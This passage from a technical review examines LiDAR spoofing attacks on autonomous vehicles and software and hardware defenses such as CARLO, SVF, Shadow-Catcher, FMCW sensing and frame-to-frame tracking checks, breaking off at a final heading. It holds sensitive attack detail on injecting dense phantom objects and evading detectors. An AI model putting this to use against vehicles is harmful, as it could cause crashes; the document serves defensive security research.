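The number of measurements may be too low for the parked attacker. The paper's simulation section sets the Doppler speed of this attacker's phantom to twice the speed calculated from its positions, but the paper's derivation sets it to half. If the simulation used the printed relation, the gap between the two speeds was double what it should have been, and the test could need about four times as many measurements. That would take around 600 ms, which leaves the vehicle little time.

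A 5% false-alarm rate is also high for a test that runs continuously. If the test ran every 150 ms on the same real car, it would raise a false alarm about every three seconds. Hu and colleagues point out that users can choose a lower false-alarm rate, but this would require more measurements or let more attacks through.

### A slow mirror and a short pulse

In a much more modest physical experiment, the researchers split the beam of a red 635 nm laser in two, sending one half to a fixed mirror and the other to a mirror on a motorized camera slider. When the halves met again at a light detector, their slightly different frequencies made the brightness rise and fall regularly, or beat, at a rate equal to the difference between them. The researchers measured beats of 24.10 and 48.72 kHz. From the second, they calculated that the mirror was moving at 1.55 cm/s, about 3% above its actual speed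 of 1.50 cm/s.

This confirms that a simple optical setup can measure a Doppler shift, which was already known. The experiment used neither a LiDAR nor a spoofer, and a car at 20 m/s moves over a thousand times faster than the mirror. Hu and colleagues did attack a commercial LiDAR in a parking lot, using a second LiDAR 1.5 m away as the spoofer, and produced two small clusters of fake points. But they did this to show that spoofing is easy, and didn't measure any Doppler shifts.

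For each point, an ordinary LiDAR records a position and the intensity of the returning light, as Sun and colleagues describe. Even with better electronics, the main obstacle would be the length of the pulse, because a short pulse has an inherently blurred frequency. A smooth pulse lasting T seconds covers a band of frequencies at least 0.44/T wide, so a 5 ns pulse covers about 88 MHz. That is twice the frequency shift of the real echo at 20 m/s and four times the difference between the echo and the fake. It corresponds to a blur in speed of about 40 m/s.

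Averaging many pulses could locate the middle of the band more precisely if the laser's frequency stayed the same from pulse to pulse. The cheap diode lasers in most pulsed LiDARs are far less stable than that. Their light typically spreads over a nanometre or more of wavelength, and one nanometre at 905 nm is about 370 GHz in frequency.

A pulsed LiDAR would need more than the changes Hu and colleagues describe as minor, which are the testbed's optics, an additional frequency mixer and analog-to-digital converters. It would also need a stable laser that stays on, which would make it a different kind of LiDAR. The testbed compared the returning light with light that the same laser was still emitting, and it could measure the beat for as long as necessary. One cycle at 24 kHz lasts about 41 microseconds, some 8,000 times as long as a 5 ns pulse. In a pulsed LiDAR, the echo from an object 8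 m away arrives after 53 ns, when the laser is no longer emitting light to compare it with.

The researchers write that their university laboratory could not build the method into a commercial sensor, and that their contribution is mainly the mathematical model.

### LiDARs that measure speed by design

Frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) LiDAR does keep its laser on. It steadily raises the light's frequency, in what engineers call a chirp, and mixes the returning light with the light it is emitting at that moment. The echo left a little earlier, when the frequency was lower, so the two produce a beat. If the frequency rises at a rate γ and the time of flight is τ, the beat frequency is

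f_beat = γτ

Rezaei and colleagues modelled a system whose frequency rises by 10 GHz in 100 microseconds. Light takes 400 ns to reach an object 60 m away and return, which produces a 40 MHz beat.

Movement changes the beat as well. To separate distance from speed, many designs let the frequency rise and then fall again:

f_rising = γτ − 2v/λ
f_falling = γτ + 2v/λ

If a car approaches the same object at 20 m/s and its LiDAR uses a 1550 nm laser, the beat frequencies are about 14 and 66 MHz. Their average, 40 MHz, gives the distance, and half their difference, 26 MHz, gives the speed. Each measurement lasts 100 microseconds, so the LiDAR can distinguish speeds about 1 cm/s apart. Lidar News' *Advancements in Coherent Laser Ranging with FMCW LiDAR* calls the method an optical analogue of coherent radar.

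Such a LiDAR could run Hu and colleagues' comparison with little more than new software. Its main drawback is price. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* describes FMCW as inherently somewhat robust against spoofing but too complex and expensive for much of the car market. Long measurements are part of the reason. Each measurement takes 100 microseconds, so one beam can measure 10,000 points a second, whereas the VLP-16 fires 288,000 pulses a second. An FMCW LiDAR therefore needs many beams to produce an equally dense picture.

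Rezaei and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no FMCW LiDAR with a steered beam was commercially available for experiments, but that has changed. In Yole Group's *Next-Generation FMCW 4D LiDAR on Path Toward Mass Production*, the American company Aeva describes its Aeries II, which measures the speed of every point, as the first sensor of this kind on the market.

### How much harder is FMCW LiDAR to spoof?

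An FMCW receiver responds only to light whose frequency is very close to its own laser's. With the values above and a range of 150 m, no real echo can produce a beat higher than 100 MHz, so the LiDAR can filter out anything higher. The attacker's laser must fall within that 100 MHz band, although it may start anywhere within 125 GHz, and it must follow the chirp at the same rate. Flooding the sensor with random pulses, which works well on pulsed LiDARs, should have little effect unless it damages the detector.

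This selectivity protects against sunlight and ordinary lasers, but not against light that imitates the LiDAR's own. *Coherent Optical Modems for Full-Wavefield Lidar* (2024) notes that FMCW LiDARs are sensitive to interference from other frequency-modulated LiDARs. Sensors that vary their light randomly are less affected by this interference.

Rezaei and colleagues simulated an attacker who first measures the victim's laser and then imitates it in a later frame. In the simulation, a target at 60 m appeared at 90 m, with a false signal 19 dB (about 80 times) stronger than the real one. This is far from a phantom car, because the LiDAR's narrow beam faces the attacker during only one chirp per frame, so the attacker can create only one point per frame. The researchers also estimate that the attacker could place the point only to within about 27 m, which is worse than the scatter that random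 timing causes in most pulsed LiDARs.

A proposed defense is to change the chirp rate at random in every frame. When the rate differed by 20% from the one the attacker had learned, the false signal spread over a wide band and no longer formed a clear peak. The remaining interference makes distance measurements less precise. With 60% variation, the signal was still about 10 dB worse than without an attack, and the LiDAR had to widen its chirp by a factor of 3.2 to compensate.

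The argument for the defense assumes that the attacker cannot learn the new chirp rate in time. The simulated attacker needed 1.4 microseconds to lock onto the victim's laser, longer than the one microsecond within which an echo must return. But the chirp lasts 100 microseconds, so an attacker who recognized the new rate early might still be able to interfere with most of the measurement. A rising frequency is also predictable once it has begun, so the speed of light may not rule out nearby phantoms as firmly as it does for a relay attack on a pulsed LiDAR. The simulation did not test either possibility.

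It also did not include a check on speed, which would require much more precision from the attacker. An error of 1 MHz in the attacker's laser frequency would appear as a false speed of about 0.8 m/s, so getting into the 100 MHz band would not be enough to pass this check.

Attacks on radar show why a speed reading alone doesn't prove that a signal is genuine. Early attacks on FMCW radar faked only distance, but Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, faked distance and speed together. Radar transmitters are easier to imitate than lasers because two radar modules typically differ by less than 1 GHz, but the lasers needed to fake LiDAR signals are improving. Optics & Photonics News' *Chip Scale Laser Delivers Ultrafast Optical Metrology* describes a chip-sized laser that measured speeds of 40 m/s in a laboratory LiDAR. Its frequency wanders very little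 and can change extremely fast, which would also be useful to an attacker.

For now, FMCW seems to make planned phantoms considerably harder to create, mainly because the attacker can add only one point per frame and has to match frequencies. That judgment is based on physics and simulation, and it would be much more reliable if someone tested it by attacking a commercial sensor with real hardware.

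### How bright should an echo be?

Every LiDAR can measure brightness. For a receiver with area A and a surface at distance d that reflects a fraction η of the light, Rezaei and colleagues give the share that returns as

received / emitted = ηA / (πd²)

A LiDAR with a 1 cm² receiver gets back less than a billionth of the light it sends to a surface 60 m away that reflects 10%. A spoofer at the same distance aims a narrow beam straight at the LiDAR, and almost 1% of its light reaches the receiver. If the two lasers are equally strong, the fake pulse is about ten million times (70 dB) brighter than the real echo.

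Hu and colleagues describe a test by Meshcheryakov and colleagues (2022) based on the signal-to-noise ratio, or how far a signal stands out from the background. It chooses its threshold by the Neyman–Pearson criterion. This standard statistical rule first fixes an acceptable false-alarm rate and then finds the test that detects the most attacks at that rate. For a measured ratio s, it raises an alarm if

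p(s | attack) / p(s | real echo) > k

The two values of p describe how likely s is with and without an attack, and k is set so that real echoes exceed it no more often than allowed. If attack pulses are brighter than real echoes, the test becomes an upper limit on brightness.

The rule finds the best threshold, but even that fails if the two groups overlap. By the formula above, a pale surface reflecting 90% at 60 m looks as bright as a dark one reflecting 10% at 20 m. Road signs and number plates are brighter still because they are designed to send light back to its source. A limit high enough to accept them also lets an attacker use a wide range of brightnesses. Hu and colleagues add that the signal-to-noise ratio is an unreliable basis for detection because it varies greatly as objects move.

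An attacker can also turn the laser down, since it supplies ten million times more light than necessary. Rezaei and colleagues did this in their simulation to avoid overloading the receiver. A brightness limit would catch a careless attacker, or one whose equipment cannot adjust its power quickly.

Following a single object over time might work better, because its reflectivity largely cancels out when its echoes are compared. As a car approaches a real obstacle from 30 m to 15 m, the echo should become four times as bright. If the attacker stands 12 m behind the phantom and doesn't adjust the laser, the fake light travels 42 m and then 27 m, so it becomes only about 2.4 times as bright. These figures are calculated, and the defense is untested. An attacker could correct for the difference by tracking the distance to the car, and real echoes also change in brightness as the beam strikes a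 surface at a different angle.

### What the full waveform contains

After each pulse, a LiDAR records how the strength of the arriving light changes over time. This record, called the full waveform, contains much more information than the finished point cloud, but the LiDAR normally looks for a peak in it and discards the rest. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* uses the full waveform to separate attack pulses from real echoes when a jamming attack floods the sensor.

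Two differences help distinguish attack pulses from real echoes. Attack pulses usually have higher and more uniform peaks. Receivers that are active at the same time also all pick up the same attack pulses, because the attacker's beam is wider than the whole LiDAR. Real echoes reach them at different times because each receiver points at a different spot.

The second difference would be hard for an attacker to remove, because they would have to hit one receiver without hitting its neighbours. But deleting every signal that appeared in several receivers at once left some attack pulses in place and removed many real echoes, presumably because a flat wall also returns similar signals to neighbouring receivers. The researchers instead trained a neural network to combine the evidence. They built it to recover a jammed scene and did not test it on phantoms, which have fewer pulses and therefore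 less of a pattern to recognize.

A phantom may also leave a second echo in the waveform. Because it doesn't block the laser as a real car would, the true echo from the road or a building behind it still arrives after the fake one. Some real objects also produce two echoes, for instance at their edges or through glass, but a solid car should not do so across its entire rear. Checking for a second echo would not work where the background is out of range, and bright attack pulses could mask a faint echo that follows closely.

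The width of a pulse reveals less about who sent it. When a laser spot covers 10 cm of depth on a sloping surface, the slope stretches the echo by about 0.7 ns. An attacker's pulses would have the same width across the whole phantom, but a receiver that takes one reading per nanosecond could barely detect the difference.

Keeping the full waveform means handling a lot of data. In the jamming study's example, a scan with 32 lasers and 1,800 horizontal positions contains 57,600 measurements of 800 readings each, or about 46 million values per frame. An ordinary network of this type would need more memory than even high-end graphics processors have, so the researchers used a slimmer design. They also needed a major LiDAR supplier to give them access to the data. Some receivers are moving toward keeping less of the waveform, such as the chip that checks brightness ratios, which keeps only three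 readings around each peak.

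## Can a phantom be recognized because the attacker can inject too few points?

Frequency and waveform checks need access to the light that reaches the sensor. Most vehicle software receives only the finished point cloud, so several research groups have looked for signs of a phantom in that data. Their defenses rely on the phantom having too few points. In 2020, a good spoofer could add about 200 points within 10 degrees, while a real car 5 to 8 m ahead returned about 2,000 points across about 15 degrees. In tests on recorded road scenes, the defenses caught most phantoms this sparse. But by 2023, spoofers could inject enough points for a complete car on at least one LiDAR, so a phantom on that sensor can no longer be recognized by a shortage of points.

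### Why detectors accept a car with too few points

A real car returns few points when it is far away or partly hidden. A nearby car in plain view should return many, but object detectors do not check for this. Sun and colleagues took 100 partly hidden cars from the KITTI road recordings and moved their points to a spot 5 to 8 m ahead, without the objects that had hidden them. Three detectors still reported every car, and their confidence changed by less than 10% in 99.5% of cases. Moving cars from more than 30 m away gave nearly the same result. One partly hidden car with only 38 points fooled all three detectors after it was moved.

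Adding phantoms to the training data helped only a little. The attack's success rate fell from 84% to 70% against PointPillars and from 88% to 80% against another detector, PointRCNN. Both detectors also became more than 10% worse at finding real cars in KITTI's hardest category, which includes heavily occluded ones.

Better detectors do not solve the problem either. *ATLAS* tested nine detectors published between 2021 and 2026, and those that scored higher on ordinary benchmarks tended to be easier to fool with injected phantoms. The paper attributes this to a common training method that pastes cars from one recorded scene into others, which probably teaches a detector to accept cars that do not fit their surroundings. In 2020, Sun and colleagues also found that their attack became more successful as training improved the detectors.

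The threshold for too few points depends on the object's distance from the sensor. In *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) counted the points on labelled objects in KITTI, a dataset recorded with a 64-laser Velodyne sensor.

| Distance | Average points on a car | On a cyclist | On a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 2,040 | 651 | 455 |
| 10–15 m | 865 | 263 | 207 |
| 15–20 m | 405 | 125 | 99 |
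| 20–25 m | 208 | 78 | 62 |

The average point counts fall roughly with the square of the distance. Even in 2020, an attacker with 200 points could match the average for a whole car at 20 to 25 m or a pedestrian at 10 to 15 m. Only closer phantoms have too few points, so the shortage can reveal a phantom that blocks a car at a traffic light, but not one that appears 25 m ahead of a car at highway speed. *ATLAS* places its phantoms at 15 to 20 m and allows up to 1,000 points, so its strongest attackers probably have enough.

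### CARLO measures how much light passes through a car

CARLO, the first of two defenses by Sun and colleagues, checks every car that the object detector reports. A laser beam must cross empty space to reach the point it measures, so the space in front of that point is free and the space behind it is unknown. A real car's near side stops the light, so the LiDAR detects little free space inside the car. It detects much more inside a sparse phantom because most beams pass through.

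The detector marks each car with a bounding box, a cuboid around its estimated position. CARLO divides this box into cells 25 cm wide and calculates

f = free cells in the box / all cells in the box

Sun and colleagues compared real cars from KITTI's training set with 600 computer-generated phantoms. The values of f for the two groups did not overlap, even after allowing for imprecise boxes. But tracing the beams took about 100 ms per car, which is as long as one frame lasts at 10 frames a second.

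CARLO therefore starts with a quicker measure, the share of points that lie behind the box:

g = points behind the box / points in front of, inside and behind the box

The ratio counts only measurements in the directions that the box covers, as seen from the LiDAR. As an invented example, suppose the LiDAR takes 2,100 measurements in those directions, and a real car stops 2,000 of the beams while the other 100 pass through its windows.

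| Object in the box | Points inside | Points behind | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real car | 2,000 | 100 | 0.05 |
| Phantom with 200 points | 200 | 1,900 | 0.90 |
| Phantom with 1,000 points | 1,000 | 1,100 | 0.52 |
| Phantom with 2,000 points | 2,000 | 100 | 0.05 |

The example assumes that each fake point replaces one real measurement and that every other beam hits something behind the box. In practice, some beams pass into open sky and return nothing, which leaves fewer points to count.

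Calculating g takes about 5 ms, but g is less reliable than f. When a box fits badly, points from the road get into the count, and some real cars look like phantoms. CARLO uses g for the clear cases and f for the rest, which brings the average time to 8.5 ms per car.

Sun and colleagues tested CARLO by inserting phantoms 5 to 8 m ahead in KITTI scenes. With the full 200 points, CARLO cut the attack's success rate from over 95% to below 9.5%, and the average success rate against CARLO over all phantom sizes was 5.5%. Most of the phantoms that got through had badly fitting boxes. At least 99.5% of the cars that CARLO rejected were fake. The researchers checked by hand the real cars it had rejected, and all were at least 40 m away. CARLO also removed some of the detectors' ordinary mistakes, such as a flower bed reported as a car.

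The researchers then tested CARLO against an attacker who adapted to it by trying to make the detector draw a smaller box, which would contain less free space. The attack failed, but the attacker could only rotate the phantom or move it as a whole, which hardly changes the size of the box. An attacker who could move each point separately would be a harder test.

### SVF looks at the scene from the LiDAR's position

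Many object detectors use a view from above or divide three-dimensional space into blocks. In both, a partly hidden car can be several metres from the object hiding it, and the detector may not connect the two. A front view arranges the points by their direction from the LiDAR, so the car and the object appear next to each other. It also reveals the gaps in a sparse phantom, because background points show through them.

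Sun and colleagues rebuilt two existing designs that combine the front view with three-dimensional data and found both as vulnerable as the original PointPillars, because the three-dimensional data dominated the decision. Their second defense, sequential view fusion (SVF), forces the detector to use the front view. A neural network first uses that view to estimate the probability that each point belongs to a vehicle. The object detector then receives these probabilities along with the points.

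SVF reduced the attack's average success rate to 2.3%, and to less than 4.5% with 200 points. The first network gave points from phantoms that had fooled Apollo's detector an average probability below 0.08, compared with 0.73 for points from real cars. Phantoms adapted to SVF stayed below 0.2.

The improvement came with some loss of accuracy on real cars. Average precision, the usual measure, falls when a detector misses real objects or reports false ones. For cars of moderate difficulty, it dropped from 76.9% to 74.1% with PointPillars and from 78.6% to 76.6% with PointRCNN. SVF also requires retraining the whole detector, whereas CARLO can check the output of an existing one.

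### Shadow-Catcher looks for a missing shadow

A solid object blocks the laser, so the LiDAR records nothing in the area behind it, which Hau and colleagues call a shadow. They examined 120 KITTI scenes by hand and found a shadow behind 597 of 607 objects, or 98.3%. In most of the exceptions, one object stood directly in front of another. Pedestrians had the lowest rate, 41 of 45, so a rule that rejected everything without a clear shadow would reject about one pedestrian in eleven.

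Shadow-Catcher calculates where the shadow of each reported object should be. Lines from the LiDAR past the outer corners of the bounding box give its sides. For an object of height h whose far side is at distance d, and a LiDAR mounted at height H, the length is

l = d × h / (H − h)

If a LiDAR is 2 m above the road and the far side of a 1.5 m tall car is 10 m away, the car's shadow should be 30 m long. Shadow-Catcher scores the points inside this area, giving less weight to likely measurement errors. A score that is too high means the shadow is not genuine.

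In tests on KITTI, Shadow-Catcher recognized anomalous shadows with over 94% accuracy for cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and took 3 to 21 ms per object. Its main advance over CARLO was covering pedestrians. CARLO relies on large boxes and on the many points that a real car returns, but a real pedestrian may return only 200 points, so an attacker who can inject 200 points can match that count.

An attacker could also exploit the defense by placing fake points in the shadow of a real car, so that the vehicle treats that car as a phantom. This might cause a crash. Hau and colleagues therefore added a second test that examines the density of points in a suspicious shadow. It distinguished phantoms from real objects whose shadows an attacker had filled with 96% accuracy.

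The method is limited to objects within 10 m, where the road returns so many points that an attacker who can inject only 200 could not replace enough of them to create a convincing shadow. At 15 to 20 m, a 2 m by 2 m patch of road returns only about 200 points, so the attacker can replace them all.

### The local objectness predictor judges a car in pieces

Xiao and colleagues also use the relation between distance and density, but train a neural network to learn it. Fixed rules have trouble with real cars that are close but partly hidden, since these return as few points as a phantom. The network, called a local objectness predictor, estimates whether each small part of a reported car belongs to a real object. The researchers reason that an attacker tries to make the whole phantom look like a car to the detector and may neglect its parts.

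The method divides the scene into vertical pillars, each covering one square metre of ground. For every point in a pillar, the network receives the point's position, brightness, offset from the pillar's centre, and depth (its distance from the LiDAR). Without the depth, the network was much worse at recognizing phantoms.

Training requires examples of pillars with and without real objects. Xiao and colleagues label these automatically, using the boxes people have already drawn around objects in KITTI. A pillar counts as part of an object if it overlaps a box, and as background otherwise. They call this self-supervised because it needs no further human labelling. The training data contain no phantoms, so the network does not depend on examples of a particular attack.

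On the road, the network gives each pillar under a reported car a vote of 1 or 0. The software keeps the car only if more than a set share of the pillars, usually 50 or 60%, receive a 1. With a threshold of 50%, a car that touches eight pillars needs a 1 for at least five of them.

The tests used PointPillars, PointRCNN and PV-RCNN, with three kinds of attack and at most 200 fake points. According to Xiao and colleagues, the predictor removed at least 70% of forged cars in most cases, against less than 30% for the best earlier defense with a similar effect on the detection of real objects. A simple filter that deletes isolated points removed slightly more phantoms in some tests, but it lowered precision, the share of reported objects that are real.

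The predictor did little harm to the detection of real cars. On scenes without an attack, average precision for cars rose by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points because the predictor also removed ordinary false detections. Its predictions were least certain for distant cars, but Xiao and colleagues calculate a less than 0.1% chance that it would delete a distant car in enough consecutive frames for the vehicle's tracking software to lose it.

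The low figure for earlier defenses is hard to reconcile with Sun's results, in which CARLO stopped more than 90% of phantoms. Part of the difference is due to the attacks, since CARLO did better against Sun's own attack than against the others. The comparison may also have used a slightly different version of CARLO. Xiao and colleagues apply its two ratios separately, each with a fixed threshold, whereas the original combines them. They also describe the free-space test as checking whether a cell contains points, whereas the original checks whether light has passed through the cell. Light usually passes through an empty cell in a phantom but not through one inside a real car. If their code follows their description, the comparison understates how well CARLO performs.

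SVF was not tested because it requires retraining. Shadow-Catcher was sensitive to its threshold. On scenes without an attack, the strictest setting lowered PointPillars' average precision from 72% to 51%, while two looser settings raised it above 77%.

### What happened when the attacker knew the predictor

Xiao and colleagues also gave the attacker full access to the predictor. The attacker then adjusted the fake points to satisfy the object detector and the predictor together. The ranges in the table cover two versions of the predictor and two voting thresholds.

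| Object detector | Attack success without the predictor | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | about 45% | 13–22% |
| PointRCNN | about 9% | 3–5% |
| PV-RCNN | about 13% | 6–7% |

The predictor still stopped between 41 and 72% of the phantoms that would otherwise have succeeded, a smaller share than when attackers ignored it. The results for PointRCNN and PV-RCNN are weak evidence of how it would perform against a capable attacker, because the attack rarely worked on those detectors even without a defense. Xiao and colleagues suggest that fooling the detector conflicts with evading the predictor, which is plausible when the attacker has only 200 points to arrange. An attacker with 2,000 points could copy a real car and would not need to compromise.

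In a simulator, adding the predictor to Baidu's Apollo, a complete driving system, reduced the success rate of Sun's attack from 54% to zero and added about 9 ms to each detection. The number of sudden stops fell from two in 15 drives to none, but 15 drives are too few to establish a rate. The predictor also reduced the same attack's success rate against EPNet, a detector that combines LiDAR with a camera, from 44% to less than 3%.

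### From ten points to six thousand

All of these defenses were tested against attackers who could inject at most 200 points. The next table shows how quickly that limit, called the point budget, became outdated. All figures in it come from the VLP-16.

| Published | Fake points | Width of the affected sector |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, Shin and colleagues | 10 | 2° |
| 2019, Cao and colleagues | 60 reliably, about 100 at most | 8° |
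| 2020, Sun and colleagues | 200 | 10° |
| 2023, an attack designed to hide objects | about 4,000 | Not reported |
| 2023, Sato and colleagues | More than 6,000 | Over 80° |

Sato and colleagues credit the last increase to better optics and electronics. Their improved spoofer injected 6,514 points in daylight at 10 m. The earlier 4,000-point attack had dropped to fewer than 1,000 points outdoors at 8 to 10 m, which its inventors partly blamed on daylight.

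The number of points injected depends on the sensor as much as on the spoofer. At 10 frames a second, a VLP-16 takes about 6,600 measurements per frame in a sector 82.7 degrees wide. Sato and colleagues replaced 6,523 of them, or 98.5%, so they could hardly have added more points in that sector.

The original comparison between 200 and 2,000 points is also weak because the numbers come from different sensors. The 200 came from tests on a VLP-16, which has 16 lasers, and the 2,000 came from KITTI's 64-laser sensor. A VLP-16 takes only 1,200 measurements in a sector 15 degrees wide, and half its lasers point upward, over the roof of a normal car. A nearby car would therefore return about 600 points at most. By this estimate, the attacker of 2020 could already inject a third of the points that a nearby car would return on that sensor, rather than a tenth.

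CARLO, SVF and Shadow-Catcher assume that an attacker can inject only a limited number of points. Sato and colleagues conclude that this assumption no longer holds. They infer this from their spoofer's capabilities and did not test the defenses against their dense phantoms, but the developers of the defenses had already largely conceded the point. Sun and colleagues wrote that software could arguably not recognize a phantom with about 1,500 well-placed points, and that emergency braking would then be the safer response. Hau and colleagues wrote that no defense would be viable against an attacker who matched the LiDAR's point density.

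### Does the problem affect only one old sensor?

To copy a car, an attacker with 6,000 points must still put them in the right places. Sato and colleagues tried to inject points into seven LiDARs and achieved this chosen pattern injection only on the VLP-16. Random timing and pulse fingerprinting interfered with it on most of the others. Sato and colleagues therefore see room for software defenses on newer sensors.

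The VLP-16 may not be the only such sensor, however. Jin and colleagues tested a laser attack called PLA-LiDAR on two LiDAR models. According to *ATLAS*, the attack can inject up to 4,200 points in any arrangement. The attack's phantoms fooled PointPillars and SECOND in 51 to 98% of cases.

Simultaneous firing was the obstacle on the VLP-32c. Its lasers fire in pairs, and the attacker's beam is wider than the whole sensor, so one fake pulse reaches both receivers at once and creates two points at the same distance. The attacker cannot put one point of a pair on a car's bumper and the other on its sloping rear window. The VLS-128 fires eight lasers at once and the OS1-32 fires 32, so even more points are forced to share the same distance.

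On the OS1-32, each group is a complete vertical column, so a phantom could not have a top or a bottom edge. The sensor's field of view is 45 degrees high, so at a distance of 8 m a column would extend about 3 m above and 3 m below the LiDAR. If the LiDAR is 2 m above a level road, the lowest metre of the phantom would be underground. Software could easily check for points below the road, although these heights are calculated from the field of view and the spoofer's light might not register equally at every height.

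Simultaneous firing makes a shortage of points less likely, because each fake pulse produces several points. The VLP-32c recorded 9,711 fake points, about 50% more than the VLP-16. Sato and colleagues think simultaneous firing alone is unlikely to prevent phantoms, and their later driving tests support this. The small vehicle stopped for a phantom wall, so the attack did not need to reproduce the shape of a car accurately. Counting points probably won't reveal phantoms on such sensors, though checking their shape may still work.

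### What a narrower receiver would change

A defender could also narrow the LiDAR's receiving angle so that attackers can again inject too few points. In 2017, Shin and colleagues injected ten points with a laser that could fire only at every second pulse of the LiDAR, whose pulses were 0.1 degrees apart. The ten points therefore covered 2.0 degrees, and sending more pulses added no points because the LiDAR had turned away. They calculated that the sensor needed a receiving angle of only 0.0048 degrees.

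A receiver that narrow would accept light from a spoofer in one place for at most one step of the rotation. At the usual 0.2 degrees per step, a car 15 degrees wide fills 75 steps, so the attacker would need about 75 spoofers side by side. Even a receiving angle of 0.5 degrees would limit one spoofer to two or three steps, or no more than 48 points on a 16-laser sensor. Narrowing the angle should also make simultaneous firing less useful to the attacker, since receivers aimed at different heights would no longer all accept the same pulse.

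The VLP-16's receiving angle can be much wider than the measured 2.0 degrees. In the same study, a weak continuous light produced false points across 20 degrees, and Sato and colleagues later affected more than 80 degrees on the same model. Shin and colleagues suspected that the strength and width of the beam caused the difference. A receiver can probably detect a strong laser even when it faces elsewhere and only a little of the light scatters into it. If so, the manufacturer would have to block stray light inside the housing as well as make the opening smaller. A useful specification would state the receiving angle for the kind of bright laser an attacker will use.

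Sensitivity and manufacturing tolerances rule out the theoretical minimum, but a practical limit of half a degree, a hundred times wider, would still give most of the protection. It would allow an attacker fewer points than any spoofer since 2019 could inject.

### Which clues survive a dense phantom?

Once the attacker can supply all the points, a low point count can no longer reveal a phantom. CARLO's ratios look normal, as in the last row of the invented example, and SVF's front view has no gaps where the background shows through. The phantom's density also matches what the local objectness predictor has learned. The predictor might still detect an unnaturally rough surface, because the best spoofer misplaces points by about 10 cm, but Sun's results make this uncertain. About 70% of the phantoms still fooled the object detectors after their points were shifted by a similar distance, though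 the predictor examines smaller areas and might be stricter.

A missing shadow is a different clue from too few points, since it depends on what the LiDAR measures behind the phantom. But on a sensor that reports one echo per direction, a dense enough phantom removes both clues. Each fake point replaces the real measurement behind it, as Hau and colleagues point out, so a dense phantom creates its own shadow. With 98.5% of the measurements replaced, only about 30 of the 2,100 beams in the example would pass through, fewer than through a real car's windows. In the worst of Sato's outdoor tests, the spoofer replaced 87%, which would leave about 270 points behind the phantom, and that might still be enough to notice.

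If the LiDAR reports two echoes per direction, the shadow clue no longer depends on how many fake points the attacker adds. Shadow-Catcher could then count any real echoes that still arrive from behind the phantom as points in its shadow. Testing this on *ATLAS* could give a misleading result, because the benchmark keeps the real echo behind a fake point in only 1% of cases. That rate imitates how rarely ordinary surfaces produce two echoes, but a phantom has no surface to stop the light.

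CARLO may also remain useful on LiDARs with random timing, where a phantom's points scatter along their beams. Many of these points would land behind the box and raise the penetration ratio, even if the attacker sent enough pulses for a complete car.

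## Does a phantom betray itself by moving unnaturally from frame to frame?

A phantom with enough points can pass for a car in a single frame, but a LiDAR delivers ten or more frames a second, and a real car has to be in a plausible position in each one. Phantoms from the best spoofer measured so far jitter by about 35 cm from one frame to the next. That should be noticeable, but nobody appears to have built a detector for it. The two published checks that compare frames look instead for objects that were absent a moment earlier. They catch most phantom cars in the first frame, but their inventors did not test them on phantoms that persist.

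### How steadily can a spoofer hold a phantom?

Sato and colleagues measured two errors on the VLP-16. The larger, 35 cm, shifts all the phantom's points together, toward or away from the sensor, while the 10 cm error within a frame moves each point separately.

The errors arise in different parts of the spoofer. When the light detector picks up a LiDAR pulse, an amplifier strengthens the signal and triggers a function generator, which times the train of fake pulses. The delay before the trigger varies slightly, and the generator times every pulse from that trigger, so a delay 2.3 ns too long moves the entire phantom by 35 cm. The generator then sends the individual signals to the laser's driver at slightly uneven times, which causes the 10 cm error.

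Neither error did much to protect the object detectors in the simulations without timing randomization. Each simulated case was a single frame, so it had no earlier position to compare with the phantom's current one.

### Would tracking software notice the shaking?

A vehicle's tracking software links detections from frame to frame and estimates how fast each object is moving. At 10 frames a second, a jump of 35 cm implies a speed of

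v = 0.35 m / 0.1 s = 3.5 m/s

or about 13 km/h, for a phantom that is supposed to be parked. The typical jump is larger still if 35 cm is the standard deviation around the intended position, as in the error model of Sato and colleagues, and each frame's error is independent. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of √2 × 35 cm, or 49 cm, which corresponds to 4.9 m/s. The phantom would also keep reversing direction. Over three frames, the implied acceleration is typically √6 × 0.35 / 0.1², or about 86 m/s², nearly nine times what a car manages in an emergency stop.

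Ordinary LiDAR noise is much smaller. A VLP-16 typically measures distance to within about 3 cm, and random errors largely average out over the hundreds of points on a nearby car. The spoofer's 10 cm error averages out too, but the 35 cm shift does not, because all the points share it.

However, tracking software is designed to smooth out such jumps. A common method, the Kalman filter, weighs each new measurement against the position it predicted, so that one badly placed detection does not make the vehicle brake. As an illustration, fitting a straight line through ten frames reduces the phantom's false speed from several metres per second to about 0.4 m/s, so it looks parked. A detector would therefore have to examine the differences between measured and predicted positions before the filter smooths them away.

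Those gaps could expose a phantom quickly. Suppose a real car's measured distance scatters by 10 cm around the prediction, a phantom's scatters by 35 cm, and the software flags any gap above 30 cm. It would flag the phantom in 39% of frames and have a 92% chance of catching it within half a second. It would also flag a real car about once every 37 seconds, so a practical version would have to wait for more than one jump. These figures are illustrative and assume the software predicts the real car's motion well.

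Sato and colleagues do not list such a detector among their proposed defenses, and nobody seems to have published one. It might not stay useful for long, because the 35 cm figure comes from one laboratory's trigger circuit, tested on one LiDAR model, and no law of physics prevents an attacker from building a steadier circuit.

### A fixed delay already gives believable motion

Apart from the shaking, the attacker can make a phantom move realistically with almost no extra effort. In the relay formula, l = s + cδ/2, the phantom stays at a fixed distance from the spoofer as long as the delay δ is constant. The same holds for synchronized spoofing if the spoofer detects the LiDAR's pulses again in every frame. If the spoofer is at the roadside, s shrinks as the victim approaches, and the phantom looks like a parked car. If the spoofer is in a car ahead, the phantom moves at that car's speed and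 brakes when it does.

*ATLAS* contains 195 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each, in which some phantoms stay at a fixed place on the road and others keep a constant position relative to the victim, to imitate an attacker driving alongside. A phantom that keeps its distance exactly would brake at the same instant as the victim, which no human driver could do. That would be a clue, but only against an attacker who matches the victim's speed perfectly.

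### Comparing detections with predicted motion

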